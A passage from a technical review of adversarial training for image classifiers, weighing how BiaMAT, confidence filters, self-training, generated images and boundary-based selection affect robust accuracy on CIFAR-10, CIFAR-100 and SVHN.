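With the plain loss, accuracy shows no visible trend as π increases. The lowest value tested gave the worst result and the highest gave the second best. After the warm-up, a π of zero would give every image its own label, which scored 50.33%, and a very large π would give every image a uniform label, which scored 49.81%. If a threshold in between were better than both, accuracy should rise and then fall as π increases.

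The six results average 50.39%, only 0.06 points more than ImageNet with its own labels, and their standard deviation is 0.33. The 50.78% in the main comparison is the highest of the six. Lee and Lee describe the effect of π as smooth near its best value, but random variation of a third of a point could produce the same numbers even if the filter made no difference on ImageNet. The smaller leads on the other three datasets are less open to this objection, because π was set to 0.55 for all three rather than tuned for each.

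The threshold matters with TRADES. Accuracy was 56.64% at a π of 0.50 but 54.04% at 0.70, barely above the 53.93% of TRADES without auxiliary data. Lee and Lee suspect that the method is more sensitive with TRADES because the loss is more complicated and has an additional weight to tune. A high threshold could also hurt accuracy by giving uniform labels to too many images that resemble CIFAR-10, though it is unclear why this would do so much less damage with the plain loss.

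There are no TRADES results for networks trained with the original label on every ImageNet image, or with a uniform label on every one. The 2.71-point gain therefore comes from the whole method, and the filter's contribution to it is unknown. The two lowest values of π gave the two best results, so a network that kept every ImageNet label might have done about as well.

### Gains on other tasks and under other attacks

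BiaMAT also improved robust accuracy when the primary task was CIFAR-100 or a set of 100 ImageNet classes. All figures below were measured under AutoAttack. For the 100 ImageNet classes, the images in the last column come from the other 900 classes.

| Primary dataset | Loss | No auxiliary data (%) | BiaMAT with Places365 (%) | BiaMAT with ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | plain | 48.53 | 49.48 | 50.78 |
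| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 53.93 | 55.24 | 56.64 |
| CIFAR-100 | plain | 24.13 | 26.49 | 27.65 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 28.82 | 29.24 | 31.87 |
| 100 ImageNet classes | plain | 29.54 | 30.64 | 32.88 |

Most of these gains are well above the likely noise, and clean accuracy also rose in each of these cases. With ImageNet and TRADES, clean accuracy went from 85.85% to 88.03% on CIFAR-10 and from 62.04% to 65.82% on CIFAR-100. SVHN was again the weakest auxiliary dataset. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, it left robust accuracy at 53.94% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.36 points.

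BiaMAT as a whole did not measurably reduce robustness on any task. But Lee and Lee trained unfiltered networks only for CIFAR-10 with the plain loss, so we can't tell whether the auxiliary datasets in the other tasks would have been harmful without the filter.

As with OAT, PGD greatly exaggerates the benefit of images that mostly receive uniform labels. With the plain loss, adding Places365 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 6.13 points under 100-step PGD, but by only 0.77 under CW and 0.95 under AutoAttack. Low confidence may be part of the reason, since uniform labels lower it. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) describes a training penalty that made networks much weaker against AutoAttack, and suggests that very low confidence was the cause. Nobody has tested this explanation on BiaMAT.

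### Keeping only the highest-ranked images

Lee and Lee also reran robust self-training on the same auxiliary datasets. For ImageNet, they ranked the images by an ordinary classifier's confidence and kept the same number for each class. They trained all of these networks with TRADES.

| Method and auxiliary images | CIFAR-10 clean (%) | CIFAR-10 AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100 clean (%) | CIFAR-100 AutoAttack (%) |
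|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no auxiliary data | 85.85 | 53.93 | 62.04 | 28.82 |
| Self-training, CIFAR-100 | 82.61 | 50.81 | – | – |
| Self-training, Places365 | 83.95 | 52.81 | 56.74 | 26.22 |
| Self-training, all of ImageNet | 85.42 | 53.79 | 63.45 | 27.71 |
| Self-training, top 500,000 | 86.02 | 55.63 | 64.90 | 28.64 |
| Self-training, top 250,000 | 86.51 | 56.27 | 66.18 | 29.49 |
| Self-training, top 100,000 | 86.87 | 56.56 | 65.40 | 30.61 |
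| BiaMAT, all of ImageNet | 88.03 | 56.64 | 65.82 | 31.87 |

Without selection, self-training caused clear negative transfer. Adding CIFAR-100 images lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy by 3.12 points, and adding Places365 images lowered it by 1.12. BiaMAT raised robust accuracy by 1.55 and 1.31 points with the same two datasets. This is the best evidence that BiaMAT can use data that harms another method. However, Carmon and colleagues designed self-training for images that a selector had already chosen, and pseudo-labeling assigns every kitchen and street to one of ten classes of animals and vehicles.

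BiaMAT's lead over self-training in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 almost disappears when self-training uses only selected images. With the top 100,000 images, self-training discarded 92% of ImageNet but scored only 0.08 points lower, a difference of eight test images. BiaMAT kept a lead of 1.16 points in clean accuracy. Self-training's robust accuracy rose each time the selection became stricter, and Lee and Lee report no results for fewer than 100,000 images, so an even smaller set might have done better.

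On CIFAR-100 the gap between BiaMAT and the top 100,000 images was wider, at 1.26 points. Poor pseudo-labels are a likely reason. In the OAT experiments of Lee and colleagues, an ordinary classifier labelled 95.5% of clean test images correctly on CIFAR-10 but only 78.6% on CIFAR-100. A classifier that makes more mistakes on the primary test set will also make more mistakes when labelling ImageNet images. BiaMAT uses ImageNet's own labels, so its advantage may come from better labels rather than from a better way of choosing images.

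### Pre-training and generated images

Another way to use auxiliary data is to train adversarially on it first and then fine-tune the network on the primary dataset. Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika showed in 2019 that this works with ImageNet. When Lee and Lee reran the method, pre-training on ImageNet gave 55.30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, above the TRADES baseline but below BiaMAT's 56.64%. Pre-training on CIFAR-100 gave only 42.36%, 11.57 points below the baseline.

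The ImageNet result should probably be compared with different figures. The pre-trained network's clean accuracy was 87.11%, the same as that of a network Lee and Lee fine-tuned with the plain loss in a separate experiment, where fine-tuning with TRADES gave 83.97%. If the 55.30% also belongs to the plain-loss network, it should be compared with the baseline's 48.53% and BiaMAT's 50.78%. In that case, and if the networks were of similar size, pre-training gained 6.8 points, three times BiaMAT's 2.3.

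In that separate experiment, models fine-tuned with TRADES were no more robust under PGD than models fine-tuned with the plain loss. Lee and Lee argue that a pre-trained network stays close to its starting point, so a better loss in the second stage has little effect. BiaMAT can benefit fully from TRADES because it trains on both datasets from the start. Pre-training also did not improve robustness on CIFAR-100, where the pre-trained model scored 28.79%, almost the same as the TRADES baseline.

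The very poor result of pre-training on CIFAR-100 may be partly due to the training schedule. Fine-tuning continued with the learning rate from the first stage's best checkpoint, which was often a tenth of the initial rate, so the network may not have been able to replace features that did not suit CIFAR-10. However, Lee and Lee say that this schedule worked better than a fixed rate.

Generated images gave higher robust accuracy than BiaMAT on CIFAR-10 (57.62% versus 56.64%) but lower robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 (29.94% versus 31.87%). Lee and Lee followed a 2021 method that adds images from a generative model trained only on the primary dataset. On CIFAR-10, the generated images did not improve clean accuracy, which was 85.07%.

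Another experiment combined BiaMAT with generated images in a smaller CIFAR-10 network. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 51.48% with BiaMAT alone, 52.74% with generated images alone, and 53.21% with both. Adding BiaMAT to generated images raised robust accuracy by 0.47 points and clean accuracy by 1.03 points, so the two sources of data seem to overlap a good deal.

### Which images pass the threshold

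To test whether the filter keeps useful images, Lee and Lee used the CIFAR-10 network trained with ImageNet and the plain loss to compute the share of images in each ImageNet class with confidence above the threshold. They matched ImageNet classes to the ten CIFAR-10 classes through WordNet and averaged the shares.

| Matching CIFAR-10 class | Average share above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Airplane | 0.849 |
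| Horse | 0.819 |
| Truck | 0.763 |
| Deer | 0.720 |
| Automobile | 0.706 |
| Ship | 0.677 |
| Frog | 0.653 |
| Dog | 0.592 |
| Bird | 0.554 |
| Cat | 0.501 |
| No match | 0.290 |
| All ImageNet classes | 0.335 |

The filter clearly favours relevant images, but it makes many mistakes. Half of the cats, four in ten dogs and nearly half of the birds fall below the threshold, so the network is trained to make low-confidence predictions on them. Most of the vehicle classes do better. This is probably because animals resemble one another. If a network gives a blurred picture 0.3 for cat, 0.3 for dog and 0.2 for deer, it has recognised an animal, but its confidence is only 0.3 because no single class stands out, even though the image belongs to the primary task.

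These shares describe the network at the end of training, when many relevant images were still in the wrong group. This is consistent with the worry that early sorting errors become permanent, but we can't tell whether those images had been there all along without the shares from earlier epochs.

Most of the images that passed the filter, and so kept their own labels, belong to unmatched classes, because those classes contain far more images. An overall pass rate of 0.335 implies that the matched classes make up between 8% and 21% of ImageNet, depending on which matched classes are most common. Unmatched classes then account for between 68% and 80% of the images that passed.

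Some unmatched classes passed more often than most matched ones. The share of images that passed was 0.750 for grey whales, 0.749 for promontories, 0.734 for breakwaters, 0.730 for docks, 0.728 for geysers and 0.717 for sandbars, all higher than the average for ships. Lee and Lee explain that grey whales and ships usually share an ocean background. They consider this useful, because training the auxiliary head to tell whales from docks may help the shared extractor learn finer distinctions.

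The network may instead be confident because it sees water. In that case, the filter is selecting images for their backgrounds, and the extractor may learn more about coastlines than about ships. Training once with these classes and once without them would settle the question, but Lee and Lee did not report such a test.

The BiaMAT paper also tests more generally whether BiaMAT learns better robust features. It uses the method of Ilyas and colleagues to rebuild the training images from robust features, once with an ordinary adversarially trained network and once with a BiaMAT network. Ordinary training on the BiaMAT version gave 31.82% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 30.79% on the other version. FGSM is a weak attack, and the difference is not much larger than chance would produce, since each figure is an average of five runs with a standard deviation of more than a percentage point.

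### Selecting images before using BiaMAT

Giving relevant images uniform labels can seriously reduce robustness. Lee and Lee tested OAT, which gives every auxiliary image a uniform label, and BiaMAT on the 100,000 ImageNet images closest to CIFAR-10. OAT scored 51.54% under AutoAttack and BiaMAT scored 57.01%. They say that OAT reduced robustness, which implies that the baseline was TRADES, at 53.93%. Against that baseline, OAT lost 2.39 points, more than twice the loss from SVHN with its own labels. BiaMAT's mistakes with cats and birds probably reduce robustness too, but by less, since most of the relevant images pass the filter.

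BiaMAT's accuracy under AutoAttack is also higher with the 100,000 images (57.01%) than with all of ImageNet (56.64%). The difference of 0.37 points could be chance, but the other 1.18 million images apparently added no measurable robustness. Lee and Lee present it as an advantage that BiaMAT needs no separate filtering beforehand. BiaMAT does work without filtering, but these results suggest that a simple ranking beforehand does no harm and may help.

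On the same 100,000 images, BiaMAT beat self-training by 0.45 points in robust accuracy and 1.36 points in clean accuracy. Since both methods started from similar, relevant images, most of this lead presumably comes from the original labels and the second head.

The estimate that 8% to 21% of ImageNet matches CIFAR-10 also helps explain the results of self-training. That would be roughly 100,000 to 270,000 images, so a set of 500,000 must contain many images of other things. Even the set of 100,000 must contain some. It has 10,000 images for each class, but only one ImageNet class matches "horse" and only one matches "deer", and an ImageNet class has about 1,300 images. At least 8,700 of the "horses" must show something else. The set worked well anyway, perhaps because zebras and antelopes are close enough to horses and deer.

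### Adding a second auxiliary dataset

The filter did not stop one auxiliary dataset from reducing the benefit of another. With the plain loss on CIFAR-10, BiaMAT scored 50.78% with ImageNet alone and 49.58% with ImageNet and Places365 together, which is 1.20 points lower. Adding SVHN to CIFAR-100 lowered accuracy from 50.08% to 49.88%, a drop that is probably within the noise.

Both combinations were still better than no auxiliary data. But adding Places365 to training that already used ImageNet did as much damage, even with the filter, as adding SVHN to plain CIFAR-10 training did without it. If the batch still had room for only 128 auxiliary images, this may be because each scene photograph replaced a more useful ImageNet image.

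Lee and Lee offer a similar explanation, that with small batches the quality of each batch matters more than the total amount of information in the data. They tested it with ordinary training on CIFAR-10, split into a main set of 25,000 images and two extra sets of 12,500, one of which they degraded with noise. At a batch size of 128, adding only the clean extra set gave a test error of 7.32%, and adding both gave 7.45%. At a batch size of 1,024, the errors were 10.55% and 10.23%, so the noisy images helped.

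These figures are averages of five runs, with standard deviations of about 0.2 points. The benefit at the large batch size is fairly convincing, but the harm at the small one is too slight to be sure of. Lee and Lee did not try larger batches with BiaMAT itself, so the explanation for Places365 is untested.

### Choice of checkpoints and lack of replications

An adversarially trained network can lose a lot of robustness late in training, so results depend heavily on which checkpoint (saved version of the network) researchers evaluate. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network whose error under a 10-step PGD attack rose from a best of 43.2% to 51.4% by the end of training. They warn that choosing the best checkpoint by its test result leaks information from the test set, and recommend using held-out training images to choose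 it instead.

Lee and Lee cite this work and always use the best checkpoint, but they describe no validation set, so they probably chose it using the test set. Their main CIFAR-10 experiments also use the values of π that gave the highest AutoAttack scores, apparently on the same test images.

Choosing the checkpoint on the test set probably introduces only a small bias. When Rice and colleagues chose it with 1,000 held-out images instead, the robust error was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint on the test set. But that 0.2-point difference is about as large as the filter's lead on CIFAR-100 and Places365.

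Using the same procedure for every network would remove most of the bias from comparisons, unless some networks fluctuate more than others. Rice and colleagues found that a network trained with the 500,000 web images from robust self-training fluctuated a great deal between epochs. Its robust error averaged 47.1% over the last five epochs but was 40.2% at its best. Picking the best checkpoint would favour such a network over a steadier one trained without extra data. By contrast, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that with 20 million generated images, the best checkpoint came at the end of training and stopping early made little difference. It is unknown which pattern BiaMAT follows.

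Lee has released the official code in a public repository, *BiaMAT*, but no independent replication or direct follow-up seems to have appeared by late 2026. Training time may be one reason. On a single GPU, TRADES took 52 hours on a CIFAR dataset and BiaMAT with TRADES took 103. The most useful missing experiment would compare the images' own labels, uniform labels and the filter on ImageNet with TRADES. Five runs of each would take about 1,500 hours, or two months, on one GPU of the kind Lee and Lee used.

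## Filtering images made by generative models

The most robust CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 classifiers now train on tens or hundreds of millions of generated images, and their developers report no confidence filter for these sets. Filters appear only in experiments with about a million generated images. The three main papers never compare equal-sized sets with and without a filter, so their gains can't be attributed to filtering.

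### How generated images go wrong

A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produces new images of the same ten classes, so unrelated images such as kitchens and house numbers are no longer the problem. But a generated image can be malformed, like a horse with five legs, ambiguous, like something halfway between a cat and a dog, or wrongly labeled. An unconditional model generates images without labels, so a classifier has to pseudo-label them and can make mistakes. With a class-conditional model, each image is labeled with the requested class, so an image requested as "cat" gets that label even if it looks like a dog.

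Clear labelling errors seem fairly rare with diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) reports that different classifiers disagreed on the labels of up to 10% of the images from DDPM, an early diffusion model. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) gives a rough figure for a class-conditional model. To build a generated copy of CIFAR-10, it discarded any image that a group of classifiers assigned to a different class with a probability above 0.9, which removed 1,083 of 104,000 images, about 1%. It kept low-confidence images because removing them would have made the set artificially easy.

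The same concern applies to training, especially because the classifier that ranks the images was usually trained on the same 50,000 photographs as the generator.

### Five generators, two of them filtered

Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 plus a million images from each of five generators. All five generators were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images. The simplest was a Gaussian distribution fitted to each class, which produces extremely blurry images. The others were VDVAE (a variational autoencoder), BigGAN and StyleGAN2 (both generative adversarial networks) and DDPM. An ordinary classifier with 95.68% clean accuracy assigned the pseudo-labels.

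The group describes a confidence filter only for VDVAE and BigGAN. It generated 5 million images with each, scored them with the same classifier and kept the top 100,000 per class, a fifth of the total. With DDPM, it generated images until every class had 100,000.

The table shows robust accuracy at 8/255 under a combination of AutoAttack and MultiTargeted. FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of generated and real images using a standard network's features. A lower FID is better.

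| Generator | Confidence filter | FID of the million images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.44 |
| Gaussian for each class | none | 117.62 | 55.37 |
| VDVAE | top 20% | 26.44 | 55.51 |
| BigGAN | top 20% | 13.78 | 55.99 |
| StyleGAN2 | none described | 2.57 | 58.17 |
| DDPM | none | 3.15 | 60.73 |

The two filtered sets gained 1.07 and 1.55 points, while the unfiltered DDPM set gained 6.29. This comparison is weak evidence about the filter's effect because the generators differ so much in quality, but filtering clearly did not bring the weaker generators up to DDPM's level.

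Filtering lowered the FID of VDVAE's images from 36.88 to 26.44, so the selected images were statistically closer to real ones. It raised the FID of BigGAN's images from 11.07 to 13.78, probably because the most confident fifth of them was less varied than the whole set. For DDPM, the researchers only balanced the classes, and FID stayed at 3.15.

BigGAN's images were also too easy to classify. A network trained on them alone had 43.34% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, 51.61 points lower than on new BigGAN images. With DDPM images, the gap was 5.74 points. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN's low diversity is the cause. The confidence filter may have made this worse, since it favours images that are easy to classify, but they did not train on unfiltered BigGAN images for comparison.

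Even very poor images can help. The blurry Gaussian images added 0.93 points without any filter, as long as they made up a small enough part of each batch. The best mix had 80% real images, and robust accuracy dropped when real images made up less than half. Adjusting the mix may therefore prevent some of the harm that a filter is meant to prevent.

Wrong labels also did limited damage. When the labels came from a classifier with only 74.47% accuracy, robust accuracy with DDPM images fell from 60.73% to 58.15%, still well above the baseline. If this drop is roughly proportional to the share of wrong labels, correcting every remaining error of the better classifier would gain about half a percentage point, so a filter that only removed mislabelled images would help little here.

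The group's best network used 100 million DDPM images and reached 66.10%. The group again pseudo-labeled the images and described no ranking of them. With a million images, the same design reached 63.58%, but it trained for a fifth as long, so the number of images does not explain the whole difference. On CIFAR-100, a million DDPM images raised the best result from 30.03% to 33.49%.

### Keeping the top fifth or using everything

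Two years later, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* replaced DDPM with EDM, a newer diffusion model. The team used the class-conditional version and labeled each image with the class requested. To build each set of 1 million images, they generated 5 million, scored them with an ordinary classifier and kept the top 20% of each class. For larger sets, they kept every generated image. The classifier had 96.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.47% on CIFAR-100.

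If the filter ranks images by the classifier's confidence in the class it predicts, as in the team's unconditional experiments, an image requested as "cat" that clearly shows a dog would rank near the top and keep the wrong label. Ranking by the probability of the requested class would avoid this.

On CIFAR-10, the team varied the number of generated images while keeping the network, the number of training steps and the mix of real and generated images the same. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 54.37% without generated images, 63.35% with 1 million filtered images, 64.05% with 5 million unfiltered images and 64.53% with 50 million. The standard deviation over five runs with the filtered images was 0.12 points, so the 0.70-point gap between 1 million filtered and 5 million unfiltered images is probably not due to chance.

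For someone who has already generated 5 million images, using them all therefore seems better than keeping the most confident fifth. The filter may still have chosen well, because each image in the filtered set appeared about 14 times during training, compared with about three times in the larger set, and this repetition could explain the lower score. No test was run on a random million images from the same pool, which would score below the filtered set's 63.35% if the filter helped and above it if the filter removed useful images.

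The gain from 5 million to 50 million images was small partly because training was short. Each of these networks processed about 14 million generated images in total, so most of the 50 million were never used. With a larger network and five times as many epochs, 50 million unfiltered images gave 70.69% on CIFAR-10, and the same approach gave 42.67% on CIFAR-100, also without filtering.

Image quality mattered more than these differences in quantity, even after filtering. The team made sets of a million images with different numbers of denoising steps:

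| Denoising steps | FID | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 62.81 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 63.35 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 63.03 |

The set made with five steps scored 5.57 points lower than the one made with 20, although the team had selected the best fifth of each, so filtering did not make up for a poor generator. The filtered five-step set still beat training without generated images by more than three points. An unfiltered five-step set would have been a useful comparison, because a filter should have the most to remove when the images are poor.

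### Weighing quality against quantity

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues measured this trade-off systematically. They used three generators: EDM, PFGM++ (a related model) and DG, which adds a second network to guide the diffusion process. By changing the number of steps for EDM, they obtained seven kinds of image with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54. They generated 100 million images of four kinds and 30 million of the other three. They don't describe ranking or removing any of these images by confidence. The labels are presumably the classes requested from the generator, because the training follows the 2023 method and the best EDM images have the same FID as in that work.

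They then trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of data, with almost every image appearing only once, and fitted a formula to the test loss:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\text{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\text{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

Here N is the number of parameters in the network and D is the number of training images. The other letters are fitted constants, and ε is an exponent, not the size of the attack. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. This remaining loss is 0.56 for PFGM++ images, which have an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for hypothetical perfect images, a gap that more images of the same quality cannot close.

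The formula also suggests when a filter could help. Keeping a fifth of the images cuts D to a fifth and makes the second term 5^β times as large. To compensate, the filter must lower FID enough to reduce the second and third terms. When D is huge, the second term is small and losing images matters little, so filtering should be most likely to help with the largest datasets. This assumes that confidence filtering lowers FID, which it did for VDVAE but not for BigGAN. The formula also comes from comparing whole generators, and may not apply to subsets of one generator's output.

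In principle, a generator can replace everything a filter removes, but this takes time. The 2023 team needed 5.37 hours on four GPUs to make 5 million EDM images with ten steps, so 20 steps should take about 11 hours. At that rate, 300 million images would take about four weeks. Generating 1.5 billion to keep the best fifth would take about four and a half months.

Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million distinct generated images, with one real image for every seven generated ones. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. A network trained only on generated images reached 71.7% robust accuracy. They used their scaling formulas to help choose the sizes of the network and dataset, so the improvement over 70.69% reflects better use of computing power as well as more and better images. The experiment used no filter, so none of the improvement is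 due to filtering.

They also found that an attack can change an image so much that its label no longer fits. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. By their criteria, 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled class, and some clearly showed another class. Preliminary results suggest that attacks during training can have the same effect. No filter on clean images can detect this, so a generated image could pass a confidence filter and still have an unsuitable label after the attack.

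### The current records

The copy of the RobustBench leaderboard from April 2026 still had the 2024 network in first place on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, the 2023 network led RobustBench with 42.67%. No higher result seems to have appeared by late 2026, though researchers do not submit every model to the leaderboard. The main results with generated data on CIFAR-10 were:

| Source | Generator | Generated images | Labels | Confidence filter | Robust accuracy (%) |
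|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | DDPM | 100 million | classifier | none described | 66.10 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | EDM | 1 million | requested class | top 20% | 65.54 |
| *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | EDM | 50 million | requested class | none | 70.69 |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | EDM, PFGM++, DG | 300 million | probably requested class | none described | 73.71 |

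MeanSparse, which modifies a trained network, has higher AutoAttack scores of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 44.78% on CIFAR-100. But attacks adapted to it lowered these scores to 73.10% and 42.25%, slightly below those of the unmodified networks.

All of the top ten CIFAR-10 entries rely on networks trained with at least 20 million generated images. The best entry with real extra images and no generated ones scores 66.56%, while the same network design scores 70.69% with 50 million generated images. Robust self-training now ranks 36th. These entries differ in data, training time and method, but the results show how far the field has moved since the experiments with web images and BiaMAT.

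Some newer work uses the generator in other ways, without adding or removing images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent improvements from teaching the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal features during adversarial training.

### Filtering tests in ordinary training

Generated images can cause negative transfer in ordinary training. *Selective Synthetic Augmentation with Quality Assurance* (2019) reports that adding unselected images from a class-conditional generative adversarial network made a classifier less accurate than training without them, although the images looked realistic. The classes overlapped in the original classifier's feature space, and selecting images restored the separation. The adversarial training papers avoided such a loss because their generated images were good enough or were mixed with enough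 real images.

*Not Just Pretty Pictures* (2022) tested filtering more directly, with images from text-to-image models. It used CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, to rank images by their fit to the intended class and style. It then dropped the lowest-ranked 10%, 25% or 50%. None of these cuts consistently improved accuracy. CLIP similarity differs from classifier confidence, but both favour images that fit their label well.

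A filter can instead estimate how much an image helps with the primary task. FROST, the method in *Let Training Guide Selection* (2026), uses the training objective on real images to decide which generated ones to keep. In ordinary training on CIFAR-100, it beat four other selection methods with each of three generators. It dropped the same share of images as the methods designed for generated data. None of the four other methods ranked images by confidence alone, and the experiment did not measure robust accuracy.

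## Choosing or up-weighting uncertain examples

Some methods reverse the usual rule and prefer extra images on which a model is unsure. In *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025) kept a fifth of a pool of extra images, favouring those near the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10, this came within about a percentage point of the robust accuracy from the whole pool. Other methods keep every image but give more weight to those whose predicted class an attack can easily change. Both approaches assume that the images belong to the primary task, because most low-confidence images in a mixed pool are unrelated to it.

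### Finding images near the boundary

An image far from any class boundary already resists most attacks, so the network has little to learn from it. Attacking every image in the pool would show which ones are close to a boundary, but Ghosh and colleagues rejected this as too slow for large pools. They score the images with an ordinary classifier instead:

1. Train the classifier on the primary dataset and use it to pseudo-label every image in the pool.
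2. Give each image a score that is low near a boundary.
3. Set the size of the selection to a share α of the pool, and fill a share β of the selection with the lowest-scoring images.
4. Fill the rest of the selection at random from the remaining images.
5. Train the final network with TRADES on the primary dataset and the selection.

The three selectors differ only in how they score images. Prediction confidence-based selection (PCS) uses the classifier's confidence and selects the least confident images first, which are the ones an ordinary confidence filter would drop first.

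The other two use the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, a list of numbers z for each image. LCS-KM (latent clustering-based selection with k-means) divides the pool into k clusters, placing the centres so that the squared distances from the images to their nearest centres add up to as little as possible. The score is the difference between an image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest centres:

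$$\Delta d = d_2 - d_1$$

If the clusters match the classes, a picture halfway between the cat centre and the dog centre has a Δd of zero.

LCS-GMM fits a mixture of k Gaussian distributions to the same numbers. The probability that an image came from the j-th Gaussian is

$$p_j(z) = \frac{\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_j, \Sigma_j)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_i\,\mathcal{N}(z \mid \mu_i, \Sigma_i)}$$

where π_j is the share of images in that Gaussian, μ_j its centre and Σ_j its spread. The score is the highest of these probabilities minus the second highest. Ghosh and colleagues expected both clustering scores to work better than confidence, because neural networks are often overconfident and confidence ignores how the images are distributed.

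All three selectors include random images because a network trained only on boundary images can overfit to them. The best value of β, the share of boundary images, was 0.4 for a selection of 200,000 generated CIFAR-10 images and 0.6 for a selection of about 53,000 SVHN images. The random images come from the rest of the pool, so most, but not all, should be far from a boundary. Unlike the top-k selections of 2019, none of the three selectors fixes the number of images per class, so classes that are easy to confuse probably make up much of the boundary share.

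The group also fine-tuned a diffusion model to generate boundary images directly, without first making a large pool of images. Fine-tuning added a penalty, such as Δd, that steers the model towards these images, but too much of it made the images hard to recognise. The fine-tuned model generated the boundary images, and the original model generated the rest. With 200,000 generated images for CIFAR-10, this method performed about as well as LCS-KM (57.4% against 57.2% accuracy under AutoAttack) and cut the total time, including generation, from 19.1 to 15.7 hours.

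### Results with 1, 10 and 20% of the pool

Ghosh and colleagues tested the selectors on real and generated images. For SVHN, the real images were the dataset's own 531,000 additional house numbers. For CIFAR-10, they were the 500,000 web images from robust self-training, which Carmon and colleagues had already selected for relevance with their eleven-class selector. Each generated pool had a million DDPM images. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with perturbations of up to 0.015 on SVHN and 0.031 (just under 8/255) on CIFAR-10.

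| Pool | Share used | Random (%) | PCS (%) | LCS-GMM (%) | LCS-KM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, real | 1% | 70.3 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| | 10% | 73.0 | 74.2 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| | 20% | 73.2 | 74.7 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
| SVHN, generated | 1% | 70.5 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.6 |
| | 10% | 72.4 | 73.5 | 74.1 | 74.8 |
| | 20% | 74.0 | 74.5 | 74.7 | 75.3 |
| CIFAR-10, real | 1% | 49.8 | 51.5 | 52.1 | 52.9 |
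| | 10% | 52.4 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| | 20% | 54.2 | 54.5 | 55.5 | 57.8 |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 1% | 49.6 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| | 10% | 52.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 |
| | 20% | 54.2 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 57.2 |

The four methods rank in the same order in all twelve rows, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. On average, PCS beats random selection by 1.1 points and LCS-KM beats it by 2.6. These results are better evidence for a selection rule than the previous section's experiments with generated images, which had no random set of equal size for comparison. But Ghosh and colleagues did not test the opposite rule, keeping the most confident images, so the results do not show which end of the ranking is better.

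A classifier is also most likely to mislabel images near a boundary, but such mislabeling did no measurable harm on SVHN. With 10% of the real images, LCS-KM reached 86.3% under PGD with either pseudo-labels or true labels.

The second table compares LCS-KM at 20% against using no extra images and using the whole pool. The hours include training and selection but not image generation.

| Pool | No extra images | LCS-KM, 20% | Whole pool |
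|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, real | 68.3%, 2.6 h | 75.1%, 3.9 h | 75.3%, 8.4 h |
| SVHN, generated | 68.3%, 2.6 h | 75.3%, 4.2 h | 75.2%, 17.4 h |
| CIFAR-10, real | 49.2%, 10.7 h | 57.8%, 14.8 h | 58.6%, 28.5 h |
| CIFAR-10, generated | 49.2%, 10.7 h | 57.2%, 15.3 h | 58.4%, 57.1 h |

Training on a selection takes less time because it stops earlier. Each epoch takes as long with a small selection as with the whole pool, because the group counted every 50,000 training images as one epoch. On CIFAR-10, networks trained on a selection peaked after about 100 epochs, while those trained on a whole pool ran for 200 epochs with real images and 400 with generated ones.

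When training on the whole pool also stopped after 100 epochs, it reached 57.6% with the real CIFAR-10 images, only 0.2 points less than LCS-KM, and 55.9% with the generated images, 1.3 points less. Training on the whole pool worked better when the learning rate fell gradually (a cosine schedule) instead of in steps. With full-length training, it then reached 59.8% with real images and 59.9% with generated ones, two to three points above LCS-KM. The group reports no LCS-KM result with that schedule. LCS-KM is therefore a good way to choose a small set, but on real images, stopping early on the whole pool gives most of the same speed advantage.

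One experiment used chest X-rays. The labelled set, COVIDGR, has 852 images, half of them from patients with COVID-19, and the extra images came from CoronaHack, which has 5,910. Robust accuracy under PGD was 53% with a random tenth of the extra images, 56% with a tenth chosen by LCS-KM, 57% with a fifth and 58% with all of them. The test set has only about 170 images, so the three-point lead over random selection amounts to about five X-rays. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without CoronaHack, so it doesn't show whether the extra images helped.

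### Hard images and irrelevant images

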